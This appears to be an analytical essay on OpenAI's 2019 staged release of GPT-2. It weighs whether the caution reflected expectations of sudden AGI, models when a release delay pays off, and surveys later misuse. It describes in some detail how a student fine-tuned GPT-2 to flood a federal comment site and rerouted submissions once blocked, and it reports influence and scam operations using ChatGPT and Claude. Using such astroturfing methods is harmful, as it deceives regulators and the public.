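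In its 2025 statement, OpenAI listed phishing, scams and personalised propaganda among the misuses it wanted to prevent. These worries were much the same as in 2019, even though OpenAI by then believed progress would be gradual, so they evidently don't depend on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford dissertation on how AI researchers share their work, also begins its account of the lead-up to the GPT-2 decision with a section on the malicious use of AI. The dissertation draws on 42 interviews with members of the research community, conducted between 2019 and 2021. The order of topics is only slight evidence of why OpenAI was cautious, but it fits the reason OpenAI gave at the time.

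### Rehearsing for later models

From the first day, OpenAI and its staff also talked about systems that did not exist yet.

| Date in 2019 | Source | What they said about the future |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | The decision is "an experiment", and the concerns behind it "may grow over time" |
| February | 80,000 Hours | Brundage: OpenAI was trying to establish "an explicit norm at AI Labs" |
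| May | OpenAI | The two release mechanisms are for GPT-2 "and hopefully future releases" |
| August | OpenAI | The problems of large models will "grow, rather than diminish, over time" |
| November | OpenAI | The staged release is a test case for "developers of future powerful models" |
| November | Solaiman and colleagues | Partnerships will be "increasingly important as AI systems become more powerful" |

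This supports part of OpenAI's later account. The caution was partly practice, and OpenAI said so at the time. In August 2019 Clark connected the practice with AGI, because he thought its developers would need historical examples to learn from. This is the closest any insider's statement that year came to "practicing for the AGI moment", but Clark's reason applies whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually.

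Rehearsal was a real reason for the staged release. OpenAI kept to its plan until November, even though further delay prevented very little misuse once other groups had larger models. It was also waiting for its partners' results, but rehearsal was probably a bigger motive than protection in those last weeks.

### Did anyone mention a sudden jump?

OpenAI did not mention AGI in its February post, May update, or August and November posts, nor did Solaiman and colleagues in the main text of their report. In February, OpenAI quoted its Charter's prediction that it would publish less, but that prediction could follow from either steady progress or a sudden leap.

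The closest these texts come to describing a sudden jump is a warning by Solaiman and colleagues that somebody would eventually have an incentive to give the public an easy tool for producing synthetic text in bulk. They compared such a tool with the DeepFakes App, which made it easy to produce fake videos, and with LOIC, a simple program for knocking websites offline by flooding them with traffic. They called the prospect "a substantial threat but hard to predict exactly when it might occur". Such a tool would suddenly increase the number of people who could misuse a model, even if the model itself became no more capable.

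The lack of a sudden-AGI forecast in OpenAI's public documents doesn't prove much about what people there privately believed. Such a forecast would have invited more accusations of hype, so anyone at OpenAI who expected sudden AGI had a reason to leave it out. Statements the people involved made elsewhere are therefore relevant too.

The best evidence is a remark Brundage made to 80,000 Hours on the day of the announcement. He called the divide between people who worry about AI's immediate harms and people who worry about its long-term dangers "super overblown", and admitted that he had helped to spread the idea in an earlier article. He thought much of it came from overconfident people who expected AI not to matter much "until it suddenly is a huge deal". He believed the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world".

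Brundage said this six years before he argued with OpenAI about it, so he can't have adjusted his memory to suit the argument. He had also worked on the GPT-2 decision and was there to explain it. In the same answer, he gave a reason for rehearsing that doesn't depend on AGI arriving suddenly. He said near-term and long-term problems plausibly involve the same organisations and some of the same policy steps, such as building connections between AI laboratories. Laboratories that build those connections because of fake news will still have them when more dangerous systems arrive.

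Brundage's remark also gives OpenAI's account a little support. He probably wouldn't have called the view that AGI would arrive suddenly "antiquated" if nobody had held it, and "increasing amounts of evidence" suggests that opinion was still changing. OpenAI may well be right that people in the company used to expect a sudden arrival. But Brundage, at least, had rejected that view by the day OpenAI announced GPT-2.

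### The other people who made the decision

The evidence is much thinner for the other signatories of the February post. The reading list for *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*, a podcast interview, credits Dario Amodei, Clark and Sutskever as co-authors of "AI and Compute", an OpenAI analysis of how quickly the computing power behind leading AI systems was growing. Hernandez, who later co-signed the May update, wrote it with them. People who study progress this way may be more inclined to expect it to continue gradually, but they could also expect computing power to grow smoothly while intelligence jumps at some threshold.

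OpenAI's staff also discussed GPT-2 in several talks that year. Solaiman and colleagues list a conference talk by Sutskever, a guest lecture at Berkeley by Alec Radford, the first-named author of the February post, and a talk by Clark at the Global Engagement Center, a US government body. Brundage and Askell took part in a live-streamed panel, which the podcast TWIML published as *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model* (2019). A remark at one of these events could still show that someone involved expected AGI to arrive suddenly, but it would take more evidence to show that this expectation was the reason for OpenAI's caution.

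Clark later criticised the 2019 reasoning too, but on different grounds from OpenAI. In an essay five years after GPT-2, excerpted by Willison (2024), he borrowed the financial traders' saying that the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent. Applied to AI, it means that a person can be right about a risk and badly wrong about when it will arrive. Clark also advised against staking policy on one specific future, especially when the case for it rests on a very confident model of the risk. A firm expectation of sudden AGI would be such a bet, so this part of his essay is the most favourable to OpenAI. But people can also get the timing wrong with fake news, by expecting it too soon.

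Altman did not mention a jump when he explained the decision in 2026.

### Who is "we"?

In the 2025 statement, OpenAI wrote, "We used to view the development of AGI as a discontinuous moment". Most of the people who signed the February post had left by then, so "we" largely referred to different people than it had in 2019. The turnover went well beyond the signatories. According to Nolan, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune in August 2024 that nearly half the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of extremely powerful AI had left.

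Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, could have remembered the release, since he had commented on a draft of the February post and was still the company's president in 2025. OpenAI may also have had emails or meeting notes that supported its account, but it cited none. A reader therefore has to compare an undated statement about what "we" believed with the account of a named participant, who had said much the same thing in public on the day.

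A statement about what "we" believed can also be true without explaining a particular decision. Suppose that in 2019 a third of OpenAI's staff expected AGI to arrive suddenly, but the people who decided how to release GPT-2 were thinking about spam. OpenAI could then truthfully say that many of its people used to expect a sudden arrival, but it would be wrong to give that as the reason for the caution.

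### Would expecting a jump have changed the decision?

Even if everyone at OpenAI had expected a jump, the decision might not have depended on it. Let M be the harm from misuse that a delay prevents, R the value of the delay as a rehearsal, and C its cost to researchers and honest users. Withholding the model is worthwhile if

M + R > C

Beliefs about how AGI will arrive have little effect on M, because spammers would do the same damage with GPT-2 either way. They mainly affect R. Write R₁ for the value of a rehearsal if progress is gradual and R₂ for its value if AGI comes in a jump. The decision then depends on expecting a jump only if

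M + R₁ < C < M + R₂

Suppose the downside of delay, C, is 10 and the harm it prevents, M, is 7. If a rehearsal is worth 4 in a gradual world and 6 before a jump, OpenAI should hold the model back in both cases, because the benefits total 11 and 13. Expecting a jump would change the decision only if a rehearsal were worth less than 3 in a gradual world and more than 3 before a jump. Nobody can measure these quantities for GPT-2, but OpenAI's 2025 account requires that the prevented harm and the value of an ordinary rehearsal were together too small to justify the delay, and that the expectation of a jump made up the difference.

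Rehearsing isn't clearly more valuable if AGI will arrive suddenly. In that case, there will be no moderately dangerous models to practise on, so developers have to use harmless ones, which raises the value of practising early. But lessons from a program that writes fake reviews may be of little use with a system that can do all intellectual work. If progress is gradual, lessons carry over better, but a developer who skips one rehearsal will soon get another chance. Someone who expects AGI to arrive suddenly could therefore reasonably conclude that rehearsing with GPT-2 is a waste of time.

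Shevlane gives a reason to start being cautious early, whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually. AI researchers routinely put their code and trained models online so that others can check and extend the work. If they still do so when somebody builds a machine more intelligent than people, he argues, the machine will spread in the same way before society has decided who should have it. The habit is also hard to change, because publications help researchers get jobs and promotions. A laboratory that wants different habits in place by the time they matter therefore has to begin while its models are still fairly harmless. This argument does depend on AGI arriving before the habits have changed.

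### What OpenAI's actions suggest

OpenAI's conduct in 2019 fits an expectation that AGI would arrive gradually somewhat better than an expectation that it would arrive suddenly. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that a staged release let OpenAI "use findings from smaller models to inform the actions taken with larger ones". That works only if the larger models are not very different from the smaller ones. In February OpenAI had also urged governments to measure how the capabilities of such systems were progressing, and such measurements give much better warning of a steady rise than of a sudden jump.

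This evidence is limited because someone could expect smooth progress between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters and still expect a jump at some far larger size. The staged method is also weak evidence about OpenAI's caution in February, when it had not announced any further releases.

OpenAI's choice of what to publish also suggests that its main fear was not that somebody might suddenly reach AGI by building bigger models. On the first day, it released the technical paper, which showed rival laboratories that making models bigger worked. It withheld the full model's weights, which would have been useful to spammers. OpenAI noted that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI as a whole, and it did not propose slowing it.

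A defender of the 2025 statement could reply that OpenAI may have expected AGI to arrive suddenly, known that GPT-2 was nowhere near it, and still wanted practice in withholding a model. The published paper is evidence that OpenAI didn't fear GPT-2 itself would help bring about a sudden jump to AGI, but it can't rule out that the staged release was practice.

### How much of each account survives

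OpenAI is right that it was practising in 2019. If it had written that it withheld GPT-2 partly to prepare for more dangerous models, hardly anyone could have objected, and Clark's remark would have justified mentioning AGI. But that explanation would not easily have distinguished its old approach from its new one, because in 2025 OpenAI still expected later models to be more dangerous. The contrast depends on OpenAI having expected AGI to arrive suddenly, the part of its account that nothing it published about GPT-2 in 2019 supports.

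Brundage's "None of it" is well supported as a description of the argument for withholding the model, since OpenAI's stated reasons, including the rehearsal, do not depend on AGI arriving suddenly. It is also a credible account of his own thinking, given what he said on the day. But it is too absolute if it covers everyone who influenced the decision, because there is little evidence of what colleagues such as Sutskever and Dario Amodei expected.

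## Was the caution excessive, given what was known in 2019?

OpenAI's staff may have been too cautious with GPT-2, whatever they expected of AGI. The caution was excessive ex ante if the information OpenAI had in February 2019 did not justify it, and excessive ex post if the delay prevented little or nothing. No visible disaster followed the release of the full model in November, but that helps to answer only the ex post question.

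People mostly agree that, in hindsight, the caution was probably unnecessary. Even Brundage conceded in 2025 that an immediate full release would probably have been fine, as things turned out. Mowshowitz granted that the worries "look silly now, but that's hindsight". The most useful evidence on whether the caution was excessive at the time comes from people who argued about GPT-2 in 2019, before anyone knew the outcome.

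In judging whether OpenAI was too cautious, we should consider both what it knew in 2019 and what it could easily have found out. Ignorance doesn't excuse a mistake that a simple check would have prevented.

### The case against withholding

OpenAI's caution most immediately harmed other researchers. OpenAI had presented GPT-2 as research and written an academic paper about it, but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?* (2019) that nobody could verify the published results without the weights and data. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, added that researchers use trained language models as building blocks. Google had published its model BERT in full less than half a year earlier, and other people had already built much new research on it.

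EFF also worried about the precedent. Private laboratories have commercial reasons to keep code and data to themselves, while the expectation that researchers publish encourages them to share. If OpenAI could withhold a model by citing safety, companies with less public-spirited motives might start to think that withholding their own work was acceptable too.

Hugh Zhang, an editor at The Gradient and a language researcher at Stanford, shared this worry. In an open letter in The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, he also argued that open code protects a field against false claims. He wrote that people would believe OpenAI because of its record, but "even if you do not lie, others will".

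OpenAI could have avoided some of these drawbacks without publishing the full model. EFF suggested giving academics full access, which OpenAI began to do only in May, and only for a few partners.

Critics also thought the evidence of danger was weak. EFF complained that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks but nothing resembling a rigorous assessment. Zhang criticized the best-known sample, a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, in which GPT-2 named the animals after their distinctive horn but then described them as having four horns. He noted that a nonsensical prompt makes nonsense in the continuation harder to spot, and concluded that a malicious person could not have used any of the published samples directly.

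Zhang later weakened part of this argument after Alec Radford of OpenAI told him that he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. In a correction, Zhang wrote that the right ones were "much closer to the cherry-picked stories". He had at first underrated the model, which suggests that it was hard for outsiders to judge.

Jack Clark, who had signed the February post, eventually conceded in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024) that "strong claims demand strong evidence" and that OpenAI had not done enough experiments to justify listing each misuse. For example, it had no experiment to support its warning about people impersonating others online. He thought the comparison of synthetic and real news articles had been more helpful. His criticism is fair even given what was known in 2019, because OpenAI could have arranged a survey like Cornell's before the announcement instead of after it.

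Zhang also divided hazardous technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Society has to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb protects nobody from it, but deception works best on people who don't know it is possible. Stalin could fool people by erasing his enemies from photographs because few then realised that photographs could be faked, whereas people who know about Photoshop distrust suspicious pictures. On this view, even if GPT-2 was dangerous, the best protection was to let everyone see what it could do.

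Public awareness of machine-written text works better against one striking fake than against a flood of ordinary comments. A reader who knows that a program can write forum posts still can't tell which posts it wrote. OpenAI had also already raised much of that awareness by announcing GPT-2 and publishing samples.

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, doubted that withholding this particular model could achieve anything. In *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019), he called GPT-2 good but ordinary work that he would expect from any of dozens of strong laboratories within a month or two. He still considered the danger of such technology real, as he had since 2015, when he trained a program to imitate individual product reviewers. The public waited six months for a full-size copy, somewhat longer than he expected, but he was right that OpenAI had no secret technique.

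People were also producing plenty of disinformation without language models. A government that already paid writers to post falsehoods would gain only what GPT-2 added to their output or saved on their wages, so only the additional harm from GPT-2 should be weighed against the drawbacks of delaying its release.

OpenAI gained a lot of publicity from its warning. Lipton reported that another researcher, Anima Anandkumar, had accused it of using the supposed danger as clickbait. He thought this might be partly true, since OpenAI had a history of playing up the safety aspects of immature work, but he also thought the staff could have been sincerely worried. Such publicity gives outsiders a reason to discount a company's own estimate of the danger, though it does not show that the warning is false. EFF doubted that any single organisation could assess its own work objectively.

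Lipton told a commenter that "a PR stunt is the wrong vehicle" for starting a serious discussion of malicious use. A related worry is that if no harm follows a warning, people are less likely to listen to the next one. Clark came to suspect that the slow release had encouraged people to copy the model to "prove us wrong". But some of the groups that built similar models had cited OpenAI as a reason for their own caution.

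The loss of credibility does real harm, but it isn't always deserved. If a developer warns of a 5 percent risk and its estimate is right, nothing will happen 19 times out of 20. If its reputation suffers each time, it will learn to warn only of near-certain disasters. It can protect itself a little by saying how likely it thinks the danger is. OpenAI admitted it was unsure but gave no probability, so nobody could later tell whether it had given a sensible warning about a small risk or a false alarm.

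### The case for waiting

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, was torn over whether OpenAI should release the model. The day after the announcement, he set out to make the thoughtful case for release that he felt was missing. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he estimated that somebody could train an equivalent model in a month on 80 graphics processors for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He concluded that other organisations would probably need at least a couple of months, which would give everyone "some breathing room".

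Howard valued that time because of the example of computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw normally help others prepare before publishing the details. When they don't, attackers can use a "zero-day", a flaw nobody has had time to fix. He was reluctant to promote a norm that such surprises are acceptable in AI.

But he thought the gravest threat was a foreign power trying to swing an election, and such a power could easily afford $100,000. The only practical defence he could see was to use the same tools to identify and answer its propaganda, and he expected a large community to do this better than a few rich organisations. Withholding the model might therefore hinder the defenders more than the worst attackers. He ended by saying "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release it.

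EFF rejected the comparison with computer security, where a vendor can repair a flaw and the researcher who found it always intends to publish eventually. Nobody can repair people's willingness to believe what they read, and OpenAI had set no date for a full release. EFF's claim that no finite period of secrecy would reduce the risks is too strong, since platforms can improve their defences and readers can grow more sceptical in a few months. But a delay helps most when somebody has a definite task to finish before it ends, and in February OpenAI had promised only a discussion.

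Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the decision in *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to Zhang in The Gradient. He worried most about astroturfing, which means faking popular support. Fake comments had flooded the US Federal Communications Commission in favour of abolishing its net-neutrality rules, but their almost identical templates gave them away. Hiring people to write varied comments is slow and expensive. GPT-2 could produce short, varied posts on any side of any issue, and its tendency to become incoherent over several paragraphs would hardly matter in a two-sentence comment. This is a good answer to the point about existing disinformation, because cost and repetitiveness had helped limit it.

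Zelikman did not find the comparison with Photoshop reassuring either, because people mostly use pictures to support what they say but use language to say it. He thought that if readers had to suspect every post, websites might verify all their users, which would end anonymity, or people might withdraw into small circles of acquaintances they trust. He disliked both outcomes. People might also write comments too long for a program to imitate convincingly, but he thought few would want to and expected this approach to fail before long.

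It was also unclear how people would use GPT-2. Mitchell tried the 774-million-parameter version through an online demonstration, prompting it with the false statement that vaccines cause autism. After several attempts, she got a fluent passage supporting the claim, with links to two real scientific papers unrelated to vaccines or autism. The passage also contradicted itself, but she "began to understand why OpenAI hesitated". Her experience supports caution, since OpenAI had not listed spurious scientific references among the misuses it expected. But she could discover this only because OpenAI had by then released a fairly large model.

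Nobody can withdraw published weights, so it also made sense to wait while the delay did little harm and there was something to learn. Kreps and McCain, writing for Brookings, approved of the delay for roughly these reasons, saying it gave OpenAI time to monitor the model's use and put safeguards in place. They were OpenAI's research partners, so they were not entirely neutral. Zelikman also thought a relatively harmless model was a good opportunity to work out rules for more dangerous ones.

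Zhang and Zelikman disagreed less than the titles of their articles in The Gradient suggest. Zhang accepted a short delay for a particularly dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a publication date if it thought GPT-2 was one. Zelikman expected a copy to appear online within months anyway, and wanted non-profit institutions to get the model under contract for specific research. He preferred an open-ended refusal to a timed delay partly because promising to release the model once better laws exist "sounds like a threat".

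The way OpenAI handled the delay is easier to fault than its decision to delay. It could have met several of these demands in February by naming a date for its next decision and giving some researchers access on the same day as the journalists.

### When does a delay pay?

A simple model helps to show which of these disagreements matter. The numbers are purely illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones for GPT-2. Let p be the chance that people would seriously misuse the model after an immediate release, and H the harm they would then do. Let r be the share of that harm that a delay averts, and D the cost of the delay to researchers and honest users, in the same units as H. The delay pays if

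p × H × r > D

which is the same as

p > D / (H × r)

With H set at 100, the chance of serious misuse has to exceed these thresholds:

| Share of harm averted (r) | Threshold for p if D = 2 | Threshold for p if D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 25% |

Suppose serious misuse would do 100 units of harm and delaying the release would do 2. If the delay prevents half the harm from misuse, it is worthwhile when the chance of serious misuse is above 4 percent. If others can soon rebuild the model, so that the delay prevents only a tenth of the harm, that chance must be above 20 percent. If the delay prevents only a fiftieth, it would do as much harm as it prevents even if misuse were certain.

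Two people who both put the chance of serious misuse at 10 percent could therefore disagree about withholding GPT-2 if one expected copies sooner than the other. Someone could also support the delay without believing that misuse was likely. Lipton and EFF mostly argued that r was close to zero. Zhang thought that H was modest, because people adapt to deception, and that D was large. Zelikman thought H was large.

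Howard's worry about foreign powers shows why a single value of r can mislead. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that spammers would do 20 units of harm, and a 10 percent chance that a hostile government would do 100. A delay averts half the spammers' harm but only 5 percent of the government's, because the government can train its own model. The delay therefore prevents an expected 1 unit of harm from spammers but only 0.5 from the government, which is the greater threat. The total benefit of 1.5 units would outweigh the delay's downsides if they came to 0.5 units, but not if they came to 2.

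OpenAI could reduce the harm from delay (D) without putting the weights online by sharing GPT-2 with researchers and publishing its output, as it did from May. The calculation leaves out the value of practising for the release of later systems, which favours delay, and the damage to the habit of open publication, which counts against it.

Withholding the model also prevents almost none of the harm once a full-size copy is public. In February, Howard, who was well informed, expected that to take at least a couple of months. Given the small but real chance of serious misuse, a delay of several months was therefore a reasonable choice, though not the only one.

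### How little a quiet outcome proves

Suppose that in 2019 one person put the risk of serious misuse at 1 percent and another at 10 percent. With D at 2 and r at 0.5, the first should have favoured immediate release and the second a delay. Then the full model comes out and nothing happens. The first person had expected this with a probability of 0.99 and the second with a probability of 0.90, so by Bayes' rule the outcome shifts the odds between their estimates by only

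0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1

An observer who had thought the two estimates equally plausible would now favour the lower one by 52 to 48. Shifting the odds by a factor of ten would take about 24 such releases, all independent and uneventful.

Even this calculation assumes that someone would have noticed the misuse. If monitoring misses half of all serious cases, the probabilities of seeing nothing are 0.995 and 0.95, and the odds shift by a factor of only about 1.05. OpenAI also released the full model in November, after nine months of public warnings and the release of three smaller models, and by then researchers had built detectors. The lack of visible trouble after that release is therefore limited evidence about what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything on 14 February.

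The absence of a disaster is strong evidence only against confident predictions of one. Someone who had put the risk at 90 percent would have given this outcome a 10 percent chance, while someone who had put the risk at 1 percent would have given it a 99 percent chance, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by almost ten to one. OpenAI had not been as confident of disaster as the higher estimate. Altman's view that the worry was misplaced "obviously in retrospect" is therefore reasonable as a judgement about how things turned out, but it does little to show that the worry was unreasonable at the time.

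### Who has to prove what?

In 2019, anyone who wanted to withhold a model had to justify doing so. Shevlane writes that AI systems leave the laboratory with a kind of "diplomatic immunity" because researchers treat them as scientific results rather than hazardous machines, asking whether they perform as claimed and whether the paper cites the right literature. EFF wanted to keep openness as the default until the research community had agreed on a process for making exceptions.

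Zelikman wanted to move much of the burden to the developer. He thought it unethical to publish models with "substantial likelihood of large-scale social damage" before countries had agreed on clear limits to their use. Somebody still has to establish that likelihood, and he suggested that the review boards that protect human research subjects might take on some of the responsibility.

In 2025, Brundage feared a demand for overwhelming evidence, which amounts to requiring a near-100 percent risk of harm before delaying a release. In the simple model, that threshold makes sense only if the downsides of the delay are nearly as large as the harm it would prevent. This could be true of a long delay to a useful model that others are about to publish anyway. But the threshold is a poor general rule, because a risk of a few percent is enough to justify an effective delay with small downsides.

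The threshold also depends on whether the developer can undo the release. Suppose it offers the model through an API and can cut abusers off quickly, so that they do only 10 units of harm instead of 100. With D at 2 and r at 0.5, the threshold rises from 4 to 40 percent, and the developer can responsibly go ahead on much weaker evidence of safety. Mowshowitz likewise says that a developer that keeps control of its model can deploy it far more aggressively, because it has better options if something goes wrong. OpenAI had no API in February 2019, so it could not give the public access to the full model and later withdraw it.

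Higher stakes lower the threshold. If serious misuse would do 10,000 units of harm, the threshold falls to 0.04 percent, and no developer could show from experience that the risk was that low. As a rule of thumb, it takes 3/p independent trials without an accident to be 95 percent confident that the risk per trial is below p. For 4 percent, that means 75 releases of comparable models without serious misuse, and for 0.04 percent it means 7,500. Track records can't settle such cases, so whoever has the burden of proof will lose unless they can argue from controlled tests and an understanding of how the model works.

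For a model like GPT-2, it seems fair to place a moderate burden on both the developer and anyone who asks for a delay. Before publishing weights, the developer should test the misuses it can think of and let some outsiders look for others. Anyone who asks for a delay should say what people will do with the time and when the developer will decide again. OpenAI did much of this testing only after February, and its announcement was vague about what would happen during the delay and when it would decide again.

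Clark has since become wary of restrictions that are hard to reverse. He describes policy as a ratchet, because governments rarely give up powers they have acquired, and he is sceptical of proposals to license AI developers or halt development worldwide. If irreversible steps need stronger evidence, that standard applies to such laws as well as to publishing weights. It applies much less to one company's six-month delay, which the company can end at any time. EFF feared that other laboratories would copy the secrecy and keep it up, which OpenAI would have found harder to undo.

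## Did the misuse feared in 2019 come later?

By October 2026, people had tried all four misuses that OpenAI listed when it announced GPT-2: misleading news, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, and spam and phishing. Most of the cases below involve far stronger models, so they can't show that OpenAI was right to hold back GPT-2. There is less evidence about GPT-2 itself, and the most instructive case is a student's experiment.

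### A thousand comments on Medicaid

In late October 2019, Max Weiss, a 21-year-old Harvard student, used GPT-2 to flood a US federal agency's public consultation with comments. The consultation concerned Idaho's proposal to add work-reporting requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020), Weiss had seen how much advocacy groups valued such consultations and wanted the agencies to understand how easily someone could rig them.

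In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss explains that he downloaded 18,896 comments on similar proposals from 17 other states. He changed the names of states, cities and governors to Idaho's and fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on the result, using someone else's free code. The model generated 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept the 1,001 that seemed most coherent and relevant. A program on an old laptop then submitted them over four days, pausing for random intervals. After 897 comments the website stopped responding to the laptop, so the program sent the rest through IP addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt.

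Weiss's comments made up 55 percent of the 1,810 that the agency received. He then asked 108 online workers, who had all passed a test on more obvious examples, to tell his comments from the others. They were right 49.6 percent of the time, about the same as chance. When the consultation closed, Weiss told the agency which comments were his and withdrew them.

The survey tested only comments that Weiss had picked by hand, so it doesn't show how convincing the other 178,000 were. He discarded about half of what he read. At five seconds a comment, one reader would need roughly 2,800 hours to choose a million this way. A less careful campaign could submit everything, but about half its comments would be the kind Weiss discarded.

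Weiss's experiment still raises a problem for the staged release. He finished it a few days before OpenAI published the full model, using only the smallest version, which OpenAI had considered safe enough to publish in February. That version was sufficient because the comments were short and he had plenty of examples to train it on. This was very close to the fake grassroots campaign that Zelikman had worried about. OpenAI had mostly judged risk by the size of the model, but for this misuse the length of the text and the website's defences mattered more.

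Schneier on Security's *Grassroots bot campaigns are coming* (2021) cited the experiment as a warning because the agency's administrators had accepted the comments as genuine. It said GPT-3 had made writing such letters in bulk "trivially easy".

### What OpenAI saw on its own servers

OpenAI could see misuse directly through the GPT-3 API, which it never could with GPT-2. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, by Brundage and seven colleagues (OpenAI, March 2022), describes what the company found.

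Brundage and his colleagues had mainly expected influence operations, organised attempts to sway the public while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI had written its rules and built its detection systems around misleading political content and, for its programming model Codex, malicious software. OpenAI stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, but their purposes were much wider than disinformation. Brundage and his colleagues gave the examples of spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies, which had featured less prominently in their early assessments.

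The 2019 list had included spam, so OpenAI's surprise was partly about how common each kind of misuse was. Racist role-play fits the list less well, because the list described people using a model to deceive or harass others, and a user who plays out a fantasy with the model may have no victim in mind.

OpenAI had also guessed wrong about how long harmful text would be. Earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI capped how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on how often people broke the rules. OpenAI came to think that short comments that draw attention to misleading material might be the greater risk. The mistake was avoidable, since Zelikman had made much the same argument in early 2019, and Weiss had kept his comments short because a longer text offers more clues that a machine wrote it.

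Other kinds of misuse were harder to foresee, and OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to deal with some of them because it had no clear policy. It also left open the question of which incidents it might still be failing to detect.

The post gives no figures for the different kinds of misuse, so readers can't tell how rare influence operations were. The mix of misuse on OpenAI's servers may also have differed from the mix elsewhere. Until shortly before the post, customers had to join a waiting list, and OpenAI reviewed what they planned to do with the model. Government propagandists had good reason to avoid that review by using something else, while a seller of diet pills might have risked it.

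### The four misuses with later models

Since February 2024, OpenAI has published reports on the accounts it bans. By October 2025, when ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks of all kinds, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Bans China-Linked ChatGPT Accounts Over Suspected Surveillance Misuse*. Anthropic publishes similar reports about Claude.

**Misleading news.** In October 2026 OpenAI described an Iranian operation that invented seven American or Western journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* reports that about a dozen real outlets published nearly 100 of these articles, mostly on the war between the United States and Iran. An operation that probably came from Russia did something similar in Africa, with articles under the name of Dr Manuel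 Godsin, supposedly a graduate of the University of Bergen. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports finding 53 articles by him but no credible evidence that he existed.

OpenAI's untested warning about impersonation has come true. Scammers, probably in Cambodia, posed as real American lawyers and as the FBI's internet crime unit. They offered to recover fraud victims' losses for an advance fee of 15 percent. They used ChatGPT to write some of their advertisements and to produce a fake membership card for the New York bar. The FBI has warned the public about the scam.

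**Abusive or faked posts.** After police in Argentina arrested an alleged Russian cult leader, a network of people in several countries used ChatGPT to write articles defending him and admiring comments to post beneath them. Their instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account. Anthropic found a business that used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts for paying political clients. Those accounts had been in contact with tens of thousands of real ones, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025). The Florida radio station WDBO reported that Anthropic described nine more influence cases in September 2026, from Russia, Iran, Turkey and elsewhere.

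**Spam and phishing.** OpenAI has banned Chinese-language accounts that wanted help with phishing. It also found users, probably in China, who wrote flattering emails to American officials and analysts on behalf of a fake consulting firm, with subject lines meant to create urgency. OpenAI could not tell whether they had sent the emails. Another group in Cambodia advertised a fake dating agency to Indonesian men. It had a chatbot play the agency's flirtatious receptionist, then passed the men on to "mentors" who used ChatGPT to press them for larger and larger payments. OpenAI thought this group was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month.

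In several of these cases, people used the model most often for an ordinary task. The false lawyers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from their victims. In February 2019, OpenAI had listed translation and writing assistants as beneficial uses, not as dangers. A developer can refuse to forge a bar card, but it can't tell from a request to translate a polite letter whether the sender is a scammer.

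### How far the campaigns reached

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. A campaign in category 1 stays on one platform, one in category 3 reaches several communities on several platforms, and one in category 4 gets into mainstream media. These are seven of the operations that OpenAI described in 2026:

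| Operation | Apparent origin | Main use of ChatGPT | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | China | Short comments and cartoons | 1 |
| International Burke Institute | Russia | Posts promoting a supposed expert institute | Low 3 |
| Fish Food | Russia | Batches of social media posts | High 3 |
| Trolling Stone (the cult leader) | Several countries | Comments and short articles | Low 4 |
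| No Bell (Dr Godsin) | Russia | Long articles and posts | Low 4 |
| Bogus Bylines (the seven journalists) | Iran | Articles and pitches to editors | 4 |
| Dark Clark | Russia | Reports to the operators' superiors | 5 |

Dark Clark is the only operation OpenAI has rated 5, and it owed little of its success to machine-written text. Its operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, where local employees who apparently had no idea whom they were working for interviewed experts and wrote the reports themselves. The operators also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. Polish media reported on one event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entry. KJZZ's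 *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says that fake material made up only a minority of what the operators asked ChatGPT for.

Fish Food comes closest to a controlled comparison. One user asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most successful had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least successful had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The posts were not identical, and this is one batch, but it would be hard to explain such a large gap in views by the wording.

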